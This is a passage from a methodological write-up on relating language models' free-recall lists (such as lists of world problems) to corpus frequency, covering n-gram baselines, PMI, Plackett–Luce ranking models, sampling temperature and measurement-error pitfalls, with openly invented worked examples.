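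Most free-recall prompts are too long for an exact match, and infini-gram returns −1 when it can't find the context. Developers also wrap an assistant's prompt in formatting markers that ordinary web pages don't contain. A few matches give only a rough estimate. With three occurrences, the only possible estimates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an item with a true probability of 5% would be estimated at 0 about 86% of the time. Even with 200 occurrences, an estimate of 15% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Kim and colleagues chose single-word frequencies partly because counts of words in long contexts are sparse.

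The ∞-gram baseline removes tokens from the front of the prompt until the rest occurs somewhere in the corpus. If the longest ending it finds is "problems facing the world are", it uses the tokens that follow those five words in the corpus. Liu and colleagues tested the method on human-written text kept out of the index. The median match covered the last six tokens of context. The method gave the actual next token a probability above 50% in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to four tokens of context.

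Those figures probably overstate the ∞-gram's value for predicting recall. Liu and colleagues found it good at finishing words and common phrases but weak at predicting the first token of a name. In free recall, the model chooses between items at the first token. Predicting "change" after "climate" is easy, but salience depends on whether the model starts with "climate" or "poverty".

Removing words from the front of the prompt can also remove the subject. For the prompt "The world's biggest problems, in order of importance, are", the longest match might be "in order of importance, are", which could come from articles about choosing a job. The baseline would then predict "salary". infini-gram returns the ending it used, so the researcher can check this and reject the estimate. It also returns the number of matches, which matters because the method stops shortening the prompt as soon as it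 finds a match. An ending that occurs only once gives 100% to whatever followed it and zero to every other item.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) handled missing phrases differently when it compared language models with n-grams of up to five words. It used Stupid Backoff, which shortens the context separately for each continuation until the whole phrase occurs, with a fixed penalty for each word removed. This avoids most zeros, but it could score climate change on four words of context and antibiotic resistance on none, and the scores don't add up to 100%. For free recall, it may be better to pool many short contexts, such as "the biggest problem is" and "the greatest threat to humanity is". Adding up the matches for all of them before dividing keeps the subject of the prompt and gives larger counts.

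Counts that match the prompt more closely don't always give better predictions, so the strictest baseline a corpus allows isn't necessarily the most accurate. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated how much different counts influenced the facts supplied by BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The effect was 2.95 percentage points for exact matches, 12.42 for co-occurrence of the answer with the sentence pattern, and 18.54 for co-occurrence of the answer with the subject. In at least one other model, co-occurrence with the sentence pattern had a larger effect than co-occurrence with the subject. Exact matches may have had so little effect because they are rare.

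### Finding a memorised list

If "health" nearly always followed "poverty, hunger," in the corpus, the continuation baseline could show that a model is reciting the Sustainable Development Goals. But an exact search would miss any published list that uses numbers or line breaks instead of the model's commas. An AND query for several adjacent items finds such lists regardless of punctuation, and the researcher can then check the order of the items in the matching documents.

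The order of the items is better evidence of copying than their presence in the same document, which isn't enough because many writers discuss the same few problems. Four items can appear in 24 orders. If they appear in the model's order in 900 of the 1,000 corpus documents where they occur close together, the model has probably learned the sequence as a whole. The researcher can also test this without a corpus, by starting a list with "hunger" and seeing whether the model goes on with health, education and the rest.

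Tracing tools can search for a list without being told which one. SimpleTrace, presented in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), adapts OLMoTrace's search for word-for-word matches. It drops some restrictions on the matching stretches so that it doesn't split lists. To ignore common phrases, it multiplies the token frequencies in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.

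SimpleTrace joins overlapping stretches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. OLMoTrace joins them regardless, so if one document contains "poverty, hunger, health" and another contains "health, education, water", it could report a match for a five-item list that no document contains.

Changes of wording hurt searches for long passages more than searches for short ones. In the test of renamed variables in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, OLMoTrace had an advantage on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens its score for ranking the true source fell 30 to 45 points behind another method's. Searching for two or three items in a row is therefore more likely to work than searching for a list of ten.

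### Pointwise mutual information and the neutral prompt

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more likely an item is after a prompt than in general:

PMI(q, i) = log [P(i | q) / P(i)]

The formula rearranges to log P(i | q) = log P(i) + PMI(q, i), so PMI is the log of the prompt-conditioned baseline minus the log of the global one. Suppose antibiotic resistance accounts for 0.5% of all mentions of world problems but 3% of those near the prompt's key words. Its PMI is log 6, or about 1.8. If the same shares for climate change are 15% and 18%, its PMI is only about 0.2. Antibiotic resistance has the stronger link to the prompt, but both baselines predict that the model will name climate change more often. Ranking items by PMI would also place very rare ones too high, because a single mention near the key words can make the ratio of P(i | q) to P(i) very large.

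Researchers can calculate both probabilities from a language model instead of a corpus. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) did this in *Surface Form Competition* to improve multiple-choice answers from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The title refers to how different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. In one question, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't among the options, and leave "Whirlpool bath" less likely than a wrong answer with a more common name.

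Their solution was to divide by the answer's probability after a neutral prompt from the same kind of task:

P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3am" after "The bar closed because". Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after "because" alone reversed the order. Holtzman and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional PMI. They also tried dividing by the answer's probability with no context, but those estimates varied wildly because these models don't learn to start a text with a fragment.

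To test whether competing wordings were the cause, they reversed the questions so that the model always scored the same continuation. "It was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 as a reason for the bar closing, and "it was 3:30AM" had one of about −20. When these phrases came first and the model scored "the bar closed", the log probability was about −12 in both cases. Plain probability and the corrected score gave identical accuracy on the reversed questions, as expected when there is only one wording to score.

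On 16 sets of questions, the correction was best or tied for best in 62.5% to 86.7% of cases, depending on the size of the model. It did badly on some sets, such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation. The largest GPT-3 scored 53.5% there with the correction and 77.2% when the researchers averaged log probability over the answer's tokens.

To apply this to free recall, a researcher could divide the probability of "climate change" after "The most important problems facing the world are" by its probability after a neutral prompt. What this removes depends on the neutral prompt. "Here are some examples:" would remove the model's general tendency to write "climate change". "Some problems facing the world are" would also remove the phrase's connection with world problems, leaving only the effect of asking for the most important ones. Holtzman and colleagues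 compared fixed options, which free recall doesn't have, but *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapted the method to answers that a model generates in a restricted format.

This model-based baseline needs the model's token probabilities but not its training data, so it can be used even when the corpus is secret. But it measures the model's learned probabilities rather than frequencies in the corpus. If post-training made an assistant more likely to mention threats to human life in any list, their probability would rise after both prompts, and the change would largely cancel out when the two probabilities are compared. A baseline from pretraining counts wouldn't include the change, so the effect would remain in the residual. Using both baselines can help locate the source of an effect. If an item is far more salient than its corpus counts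 predict but has an ordinary ratio between the two prompts, its salience probably comes from something that affects it in many contexts, such as post-training or an undercount in the corpus.

### Both kinds of frequency in one model's answers

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied both kinds of frequency in a task close to free recall. They had OLMo-7B, an early base model, complete openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, along with a similar prompt about clothing. They sampled 300 continuations per culture, 100 each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor". A second model then extracted the foods and garments, which the researchers call symbols.

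Their method, MEMOED, searches the model's pretraining corpus, Dolma, for documents that link a symbol to a culture. To judge whether a document is about the culture, it calculates

log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures).

A score of zero or more means that the document mentions the culture at least as often as all the others combined. Such a document counts as evidence if the culture and the symbol appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text the model could read at once. A score between −1 and 0 means that the document mentions the culture at least half as often as the others combined. Such a document counts only if the culture and the symbol appear within two sentences of each other.

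The contribution score is the number of these documents divided by the number that contain the symbol. If 100,000 documents mention kimonos and 40,000 of them count as evidence for Japan, the score is 0.40. MEMOED compares the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the symbol, and classifies the symbol as memorised for a culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. When the model produced the symbol for five cultures or fewer, MEMOED instead selects the culture with the highest score, if that score exceeds 1/110. "Memorised" here means that the corpus links the symbol to that culture, not that the model copied a passage.

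Li and colleagues also identified widespread symbols, which the model produced for at least 55 of the 110 cultures. Examples are chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Counting distinct symbols gives a very different picture from counting responses:

| Kind of symbol | Distinct foods | Food responses | Distinct garments | Clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture | 46.1% | 4.1% | 25.8% | 0.8% |
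| Widespread | 4.1% | 79.2% | 10.9% | 91.1% |

MEMOED traced almost half of the distinct foods to a link with a particular culture, but the model seldom named them for that culture. Most of its answers came from the same 98 foods and 110 garments. The rest were mainly symbols memorised for another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour, or more general versions of memorised symbols, such as "robe".

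Frequency connected with the prompt helps explain the memorised symbols. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised symbols, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had at least one memorised garment for only 45 of the 110 cultures.

Global frequency helps to explain why the model used some widespread symbols for more cultures than others. Li and colleagues calculated an overshadowing ratio for each widespread symbol by dividing its count by the count of each memorised symbol and averaging the results. The ratio's rank correlation with the number of cultures for which the model used the symbol was 0.52 for food and 0.55 for clothing. Because the divisors are the same for every widespread symbol, this ratio ranks them in the same order as global count, so the model tended to use the more frequent ones for more cultures. Counting documents instead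 of mentions gave a similar correlation for clothing (0.52) but a lower one for food (0.36).

Almost all the widespread garments had an overshadowing ratio above 1,000, but this ratio is a mean, which exaggerates the typical gap. For example, if three memorised symbols have 100, 10,000 and 1 million mentions, a widespread symbol with 1 million mentions has a mean ratio to them of about 3,400 but a median ratio of 100.

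The study also doesn't fully separate overall frequency from frequency given the prompt. "Chicken" is common overall, but probably also after "likes to eat", whatever the neighbour's culture. Li and colleagues accounted for the culture but not the rest of the prompt, so a baseline that measures how often each symbol follows the prompt's wording might explain some of the widespread symbols better than overall counts do.

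Nearly all the evidence comes from one early model. The researchers repeated two of the correlations on a newer version, OLMo-7B-0424, and got similar values, but used only ten cultures for one of the two correlations. People from eight cultures largely agreed with MEMOED's results on which garments were typical of their own culture, but agreed less with its results on food.

The researchers also set the thresholds by hand. Lowering the z-score threshold from 2.6 to 2 barely changed the correlation between memorised symbols and how often a culture appears in the corpus. The 46% and 26% figures depend more directly on the threshold. Among seven values, no z-score can exceed the square root of 6, or about 2.45, which is below the 2.6 threshold. MEMOED could therefore never classify as memorised a symbol that the model produced for six or seven cultures, even if every document linked it to just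 one of them.

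## Statistical models of recall order and log frequency

A researcher with both corpus counts and sampled lists can estimate how strongly recall follows frequency and identify the items that depart from the trend. All numbers in this example are invented. The last column is the share of a model's lists that open with each item.

| Item | Global count | Prompt-conditioned count | Observed first-mention share |
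|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1,000 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Climate change | 400 | 200 | 0.55 |
| Poverty | 300 | 90 | 0.20 |
| Pandemics | 50 | 40 | 0.13 |
| Asteroids | 5 | 1 | 0.02 |

### Rank correlation and partial correlation

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For n items without ties, it equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

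where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. War is first by global count but fourth by first-mention share, so its d is 3. Climate change, poverty and pandemics each differ by one place, and asteroids are last in both orders. The squared differences add up to 12, which gives a correlation of 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The prompt-conditioned counts put the five items in exactly the observed order, so their correlation is 1.

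A rank correlation of 1 can still leave something for u, the residual salience, to explain, because ranks discard the sizes of differences. Poverty has 4.5 times war's prompt-conditioned count but comes first in only twice as many lists, while climate change has 2.2 times poverty's count and comes first in 2.75 times as many. A correlation is also a single number for the whole set of items, so it can't show which items depart from the trend.

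Partial correlation, the method Nishida and colleagues used for names, also allows for a third variable. If x is recall, y is how important people rate each problem, and z is log frequency, it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose recall correlates 0.6 with importance and 0.7 with log frequency, and importance and log frequency correlate 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation between recall and importance, controlling for log frequency, is then 0.25/0.62, or about 0.40. A partial correlation still averages over all the items and ignores how they compete for places. If more lists open with climate change, fewer can open with anything else, even if nothing about the other items has changed.

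### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model builds a list one item at a time. Each item has a weight, and the chance that it comes next is its weight divided by the total weight of the items not yet on the list. For free recall, the weight can combine frequency with everything else that makes an item come to the fore:

P(i next) = f_i^b exp(u_i) / Σ f_j^b exp(u_j)

Here f_i is the count for item i, b is the frequency slope, u_i is the item's residual salience, and the sum runs over the items still available, including i. If b is 1 and every u is zero, the first-mention shares equal the items' shares of the total count. If b is 0.5 instead, an item with four times as many mentions as another is only twice as likely to come next.

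Dividing the probability of item i by that of item j cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

log [P(i) / P(j)] = b(log f_i − log f_j) + (u_i − u_j).

Statisticians use the same form for sports results. In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a horse's own ability to the effects of covariates, which are measured features such as race conditions. In free recall, u replaces ability and log frequency is the covariate.

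In the Plackett–Luce model, the log odds between two items don't depend on which other items are available. According to *Preselection Bandits* (2019), it is the only model with this property that also satisfies the rest of Luce's choice axiom. Real lists can easily violate this property. If "climate change" and "global warming" are separate items, naming the first should make the second much less likely, but the model raises the chance of every remaining item by the same factor. Merging such variants into one item before fitting the model avoids this particular failure.

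*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) describes an equivalent version that is easy to simulate. Each item's score is b log f + u plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and sorting the items from highest to lowest score gives one simulated list. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand lists to compare with the real ones.

### The worked example

With b = 0.5 and every u at zero, each item's weight is the square root of its count. The square roots of the global counts are 31.6, 20.0, 17.3, 7.1 and 2.2, which add up to about 78.3. War should therefore come first in 31.6/78.3 = 40.4% of lists. The table compares the expected and observed shares. Each log ratio is the natural logarithm of the observed share divided by the expected share.

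| Item | Observed | Expected, global | Log ratio | Expected, prompt-conditioned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.10 | 0.404 | −1.40 | 0.126 | −0.23 |
| Climate change | 0.55 | 0.256 | +0.77 | 0.399 | +0.32 |
| Poverty | 0.20 | 0.221 | −0.10 | 0.268 | −0.29 |
| Pandemics | 0.13 | 0.090 | +0.36 | 0.179 | −0.32 |
| Asteroids | 0.02 | 0.029 | −0.36 | 0.028 | −0.34 |

Climate change comes first more than twice as often as expected from the global baseline, and war only a quarter as often. Using the prompt-conditioned counts instead removes most of war's deficit and reduces, but does not eliminate, the excess for climate change.

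The log ratios aren't quite the values of u. The shares must add up to 1, so a large excess for climate change pushes the other items' ratios down. Only differences between items affect the probabilities, so the usual convention is to subtract the average, which makes the u values add up to zero. With the global counts, this gives +0.91 for climate change, +0.51 for pandemics, +0.04 for poverty, −0.21 for asteroids and −1.25 for war. With the prompt-conditioned counts, climate change has +0.49 and the other four lie between −0.06 and −0.17. Poverty's log ratio of −0.29 therefore mostly reflects climate change's large share and isn't evidence that the model avoids poverty.

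Once climate change is on the list, the model divides each remaining weight by their sum. The other items' observed shares add up to 0.45, so the model with u predicts that poverty comes second in 0.20/0.45 = 44.4% of the lists that open with climate change.

| Second item, after climate change | Frequency alone, global | Frequency alone, prompt-conditioned | With u |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.543 | 0.210 | 0.222 |
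| Poverty | 0.297 | 0.446 | 0.444 |
| Pandemics | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.289 |
| Asteroids | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.044 |

The last column is the same for both sets of counts because u makes up for whatever frequency leaves out. The prompt-conditioned baseline comes very close to that column without u, since climate change was the only item it got badly wrong. The second items in real lists can test these predictions. If pandemics came second in 60% of the lists that open with climate change, something about climate change would be making pandemics more likely to come next.

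### Sampling temperature

Most software that samples from a language model has a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. When each item is a single choice, this gives

log [P_T(i) / P_T(j)] = (1/T) log [P(i) / P(j)],

so a temperature of 0.5 doubles every log odds, and with it both b and u. In the example, climate change is 5.5 times as likely as war to come first. At a temperature of 0.5 it would be about 30 times as likely and would open 82% of the lists, and at a temperature of 2 it would be only 2.3 times as likely.

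A slope of 0.5 from one study and 1.0 from another could therefore come from the same model at different temperatures. The ratio u/b doesn't change with temperature, because temperature scales u and b by the same factor. With the global counts, climate change has a ratio of 0.91/0.5 = 1.82, and exp(1.82) is about 6.2, so the model recalls it like an average item with about 6.2 times as many mentions. Post-training can also sharpen a model's probabilities, which is one reason to compare a base model and its assistant on u/b as well as on b.

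The rule fails when items have several tokens, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "poverty" 60% of the time and "nuclear" 40%, and follows "nuclear" equally often with "war" and "proliferation". Poverty is then three times as likely as nuclear war. A temperature of 0.5 would make it nine times as likely if each item were a single token, but here makes it only 4.5 times as likely, because the first choice is between "poverty" and "nuclear", and "nuclear" has the combined probability of both its items. Sampling at a temperature of 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, avoids the problem.

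Researchers who want to imitate people's lists may prefer to always take the most likely next animal, which Heineman and colleagues found produced more human-like sequences than drawing at random. But lists made this way are useless for estimating u, because they all start with the same item.

### Why b and u are hard to separate

With a separate u for every item, the first-mention shares can't determine b. Raising b by δ and lowering each u_i by δ log f_i leaves every probability unchanged. The example used b = 0.5, but b = 0 would fit just as well if u were the log of each observed share. Longer or additional lists don't help, because both versions give the same probabilities for every possible list.

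*Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) reviews how statisticians have dealt with this. Some early models left out individual effects, assuming that the covariates fully explain the scores. In free recall, that means setting every u to zero, which gives a slope but no residual salience. Later models kept the individual effects and used either a prior or an orthogonality constraint. A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible, such as that the u values come from a normal distribution centred on zero. An orthogonality constraint requires the individual effects to be uncorrelated with the covariate.

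*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) instead assumes that covariates explain most items and that only a few have an individual effect. This assumption would suit a researcher who expects frequency to explain the recall order of all but one or two world problems.

The choice of constraint changes both the slope and the estimates of u. With the prompt-conditioned counts, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all five observed shares makes u uncorrelated with log frequency, gives a slope of 0.58, and puts climate change 0.41 above the average u of the other four. If the researcher instead assumes that climate change is the only exception and fits the line to the other four, the slope is 0.51 and climate change is 0.59 above their average. Because the same data give different results, a paper that reports u should name its constraint.

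Even with a constraint, estimating b takes many items. The straight line through the five global counts has a slope of 0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 1.13. A million more lists would measure each item's share more precisely but would barely narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from how far the five items scatter around the line.

Using several prompts can get around this constraint. Liu, Lin and colleagues allow covariates to vary from one comparison to the next, as conditions do between horse races. They show that the effects can be separated only if the covariate differences between items can't all be reproduced by giving each item one fixed score. Global frequency doesn't meet this condition because it is the same for every prompt, but prompt-conditioned frequency can. For example, antibiotic resistance is probably much more common in text about threats to health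 than in text about threats to the economy. If the model names it more often for the health prompt, the size of the change helps to estimate b. This only works if u stays the same across prompts. If antibiotic resistance were salient for the health prompt but not for the economy prompt, the method would attribute that difference to frequency.

### Separate models for inclusion and order

Like Smith's index, a single u mixes how often an item appears with how early it appears. Fitting two models keeps them apart. One is a logistic regression for whether the list includes the item at all:

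log [P(i in list) / P(i not in list)] = a + b′ log f_i + v_i,

where a sets the overall level, b′ is the frequency slope for inclusion and v_i is the item's own residual. The other is the Plackett–Luce model for the order of the items that do appear. Frequency could have a steep slope in one and a shallow slope in the other.

Nighojkar and colleagues made a similar distinction when they scored predictions of people's lists. They measured coverage, the share of the items on a list that a method considers at all, separately from whether it could guess the next item. The method based on common internet words covered 96.4% of the items but never guessed the next one correctly. RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks, guessed the next item 4.9% of the time, but it would have ranked lower on coverage alone because it covered 76.2% of the items on average across its prompts.

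Analysing the order of the listed items separately from which items were listed is safe only if the order did not affect which items made the list. Suppose climate change, poverty and war have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model stops after two items. The weights imply that climate change should come before poverty 3.5 times as often as after it, but among lists that contain both, the ratio is only 2.7. War is more likely to come second after climate change than after poverty, so more of the lists that start with climate change are excluded from the comparison. When a prompt asks for a fixed number of items, keeping the unlisted items in the Plackett–Luce denominators at every draw removes this bias.

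### Similarity to the previous item

People asked to name animals tend to list several pets, then several farm animals, and so on. Psychologists have built models of memory search to explain this. In *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) gave 141 students three minutes to type as many animals as they could. The students named 36.8 animals on average, and 369 different animals in all. Heineman and colleagues later used these lists.

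Hills and colleagues modelled each choice with two cues. One was the animal's frequency in Wikipedia, and the other was its similarity to the animal just before it. They measured similarity with BEAGLE, a program that represents words as vectors based on the words that appear around them, trained on 400 million words of Wikipedia. In the notation used here, with ℓ for the last item, the model is

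P(i next) = f_i^b s(ℓ, i)^c / Σ f_j^b s(ℓ, j)^c,

where s is similarity and c controls how much it matters. If c is 2, an item twice as similar to the last one is four times as likely to come next, other things being equal.

They fitted the exponents separately for each student and compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The table gives the median improvement over a model that picks every remaining animal with equal probability.

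| Model | Improvement in BIC | Frequency exponent | Similarity exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 75.5 | 8.47 | – |
| Similarity only | 70.1 | – | 4.34 |
| Both at every step | 98.6 | 5.80 | 3.29 |
| Both, with switches between hand-coded groups | 100.1 | 7.22 | 5.03 |
| Both, with switches where similarity drops | 104.8 | 6.64 | 4.73 |

A model using both frequency and similarity fitted every student better than a model using either cue alone. Adding similarity also lowered the frequency exponent by about a third, so a recall model that ignores similarity may overstate b. The exponents are much larger than the slopes in the invented example, but the sizes aren't comparable because the exponents depend on how the researchers scaled the frequency cue.

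The last two models use similarity to search within a group of animals and frequency alone to find a new group. The last model places a switch between groups where the similarity between consecutive animals dips and then recovers. It fitted 131 of the 141 students better than the model that used both similarity and frequency at every step. But identifying a dip requires information about the animal that the model then has to predict and the one after it, so part of the advantage may come from using this information in advance.

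Whether people switch on purpose is disputed. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging* (Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, 2015) produced similar clusters using a random walk through a network of word associations, with no decision to switch. *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* (Jones, Hills and Todd, 2015) defended the two-stage model in reply. A researcher measuring salience doesn't need to settle this, because both accounts imply that an item's place in the recall order can depend on its neighbour.

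Language models don't necessarily balance the two cues as people do. When Heineman and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat to generate lists of animals, the lists scored 0.036 for overlap with the students' sequences. Adding a cue for how often students named each animal raised the score to 0.214, close to the students' own score of 0.220. Without the cue, the model left a group of related animals after 1.23 items on average, compared with 2.14 for the students.

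A model without the similarity term s would give biodiversity loss a high u if it often followed climate change, even if biodiversity loss almost never came first in a list. A useful check is to estimate u from first items alone and then from whole lists with s included. BEAGLE also learns its similarities from text, so even s partly measures how words are used together in the corpus.

### Uncertainty and held-out lists

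Each estimate of u needs an interval because its precision depends on the number of lists sampled. This is easiest to see with differences between items. In the example with global counts, the gap in u between climate change and war is log 5.5 − 0.5 × log 0.4, or 2.16. If the shares come from 1,000 lists, 550 open with climate change and 100 with war. The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/550 + 1/100) = 0.11, so the 95% interval for the gap is 1.95 to 2.38. With the same shares from 100 lists, it would be 1.49 to 2.84.

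These intervals treat the slope b as known. If b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the gap between climate change and war would range from 1.98 to 2.35, a fairly small change because their counts are similar. The gap between climate change and asteroids would fall from 2.00 to 0.25 as b increased. For items with very different counts, uncertainty about b can affect the gap far more than the number of lists does.

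A Bayesian model that estimates b and u together includes both kinds of uncertainty in its intervals. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) used a similar design in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* to study whether models come to represent phrases such as "pick up" as single units. For OLMo 3 7B, they took counts of 4,081 phrases from infini-gram's index of Dolma v1.7. Their regression included each phrase's log frequency, the log odds that "up" follows the verb, and a random intercept for each phrase, which has the same role as u. They found separate effects of frequency and predictability, and reported 95% credible intervals for both. A recall study could keep this structure and replace the outcome with the Plackett–Luce probability of each list. For pairwise comparisons, Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) derived intervals without a Bayesian model in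 *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*. All of these methods account for errors in the counts only if the researcher models those errors too.

Adding a u for every item always improves the fit to the lists used for estimation, so a fair comparison needs new lists. The researcher fits one model with frequency alone and another with frequency and u, then calculates the average log probability that each assigns to the new lists. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) calls the difference between two such averages the delta log-likelihood and uses it to measure how well a language model helps to predict reading times. In the worked example, adding u would raise the average log probability of the first item by about 0.30 with the global counts but only 0.05 with the prompt-conditioned ones. These gains correspond to increases of about 35% and 5% in the typical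 probability of the actual first item, minus a little for errors in estimating u.

If the estimated values of u improve predictions for new lists from the same prompt, they are stable, but they could still reflect that prompt's wording. Holding out whole prompts is a harder test. If values estimated from "List the most important problems facing the world" also improve predictions for "What should humanity worry about most?", they are less likely to come from one memorised continuation. Holding out items tests only the slope on log frequency, because a new item has no estimated u.

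### Residualising one predictor on another

A researcher may want to add a predictor that is correlated with frequency, such as people's ratings of how important each problem is, but the correlation can make the two effects hard to separate. Studies of reading face the same difficulty with surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability in its context, because rare words tend to have high surprisal. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that surprisal improved predictions of reading times in Spanish even after allowing for frequency and word length. The standardised effect was 0.073 when the language model could use the previous 20 words and 0.050 when it could use only three.

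How much of reading time context explains is a harder question, because surprisal and frequency overlap. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, removed the overlap by residualising surprisal. If S is surprisal and F is the negative log of frequency, both measured from their averages, the new predictor is

S′ = S − [Cov(S, F) / Var(F)] × F.

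S′ is uncorrelated with F, so it represents only the part of surprisal that frequency can't predict. The researchers applied this to eye-tracking data in 11 languages, in which surprisal and frequency correlated at 0.57. They fitted three models, each with frequency, word length and one other predictor: ordinary surprisal, pointwise mutual information or S′. All three explained exactly the same total variance because they contained the same information, but context's share of the explained variance was much smaller with S′.

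Opedal and colleagues gave the whole overlap to frequency because frequency has a well-established effect on reading. They also tried giving it to surprisal instead. Frequency still explained more than surprisal in most languages, which makes their conclusion about reading more convincing than if they had tried only one allocation.

The algebra is the same for recall. Suppose an item's log score is 0.5 log f + 0.4V, where V is its importance rating, and V rises by 0.6 on average for each unit of log frequency. Leaving out constants, the score can also be written as

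0.74 log f + 0.4(V − 0.6 log f).

Residualising importance leaves its coefficient at 0.4 but raises the frequency slope from 0.5 to 0.74. It therefore adds no evidence about whether importance affects recall and only assigns the overlap between the two predictors to frequency. Requiring u to be uncorrelated with log frequency does the same. Researchers can see how much this choice matters by reporting the analysis both ways, as Opedal and colleagues did.

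Fitting importance and log frequency together in one model recovers the full importance coefficient of 0.4 in the example. Estimating u from frequency alone and then regressing what remains on the importance ratings understates the effect of importance, because the first step removes the overlap between the two predictors from recall but not from the ratings. If importance and log frequency have a correlation of 0.7, this two-step method multiplies the coefficient by 1 − 0.7², which reduces 0.4 to about 0.2.

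## How frequency effects can remain in the residual

A positive u should mean that a language model names an item more readily than its frequency predicts. But u also includes any error in the fitted model, such as a wrong estimate of the frequency effect. If the estimated slope is too small, common items will have a positive u even when nothing except frequency affects recall.

### Random error in the counts

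Let x be the logarithm of the frequency that actually affects recall, measured from the average item, and suppose that an item's score is y = bx + u. The researcher never sees x. Missed synonyms, ambiguous words and the like mean that the measured value is w = x + e, where e is an error unrelated to x or u. If u is also unrelated to x, the slope of a straight line fitted to y and w is

Cov(w, y) / Var(w) = b Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e)) = λb.

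The fraction λ, which *Regression dilution bias* calls the reliability ratio, is below 1 whenever there is any error. Subtracting the fitted effect from the score leaves

y − λbw = u + (1 − λ)bx − λbe.

The term (1 − λ)bx is the part of the frequency effect that the control does not remove, and −λbe comes from the error in that item's count.

Suppose x has a standard deviation of 1.0 in log10 units and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical count is wrong by a factor of about three. Then λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. An item two units above the mean is 100 times as common as a typical item, and it keeps 0.2 × 2 × b = 0.4b of false salience. If the slope b is 0.5 per natural log unit, it is 1.15 per log10 unit. Then 0.4b is 0.46, and the model would seem to favour the item by a factor of 1.6. An item of average frequency gets the same 0.4b if the researcher undercounts it by a factor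 of three.

Plotting the residuals against the measured counts won't reveal any of this, because fitting the line makes the two uncorrelated. The formula is exact only for straight-line regression. For logistic regression, a close relative of the Plackett–Luce model, it is approximate and works best when the effect or the error is small (Nab and Groenwold, 2021, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*).

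### False effects of importance

Researchers can easily mistake the leftover frequency effect for an effect of importance. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days on which temperature explained the whole connection. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 when they controlled for recorded temperature. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation was 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and the correlation remained significant 92% of the time when they controlled for the ratings.

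They also calculated how often a test that should give 5% false positives would find an effect that isn't there. In this table, the correlation is between the confounder and both the predictor and the outcome, and the reliability applies to both the predictor and the confounder.

| Sample size | Correlation | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
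| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples worsen the problem because they make the leftover effect easier to detect. Error rates usually peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, the correlations are too weak to reach significance, and above it, the control removes most of the confounding.

To apply the same calculation to recall, suppose log frequency correlates 0.7 with recall and 0.5 with importance ratings. If importance has no effect of its own, recall and importance correlate 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With λ at 0.8, the measured counts correlate only 0.63 with recall and 0.45 with importance, and controlling for them leaves a partial correlation of 0.10 between recall and importance. This would be significant about 10% of the time in a study of 50 items and almost 90% of the time with 1,000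 items. Sampling more lists from the model also makes a false positive more likely, because it removes noise from recall and so strengthens the correlation with frequency.

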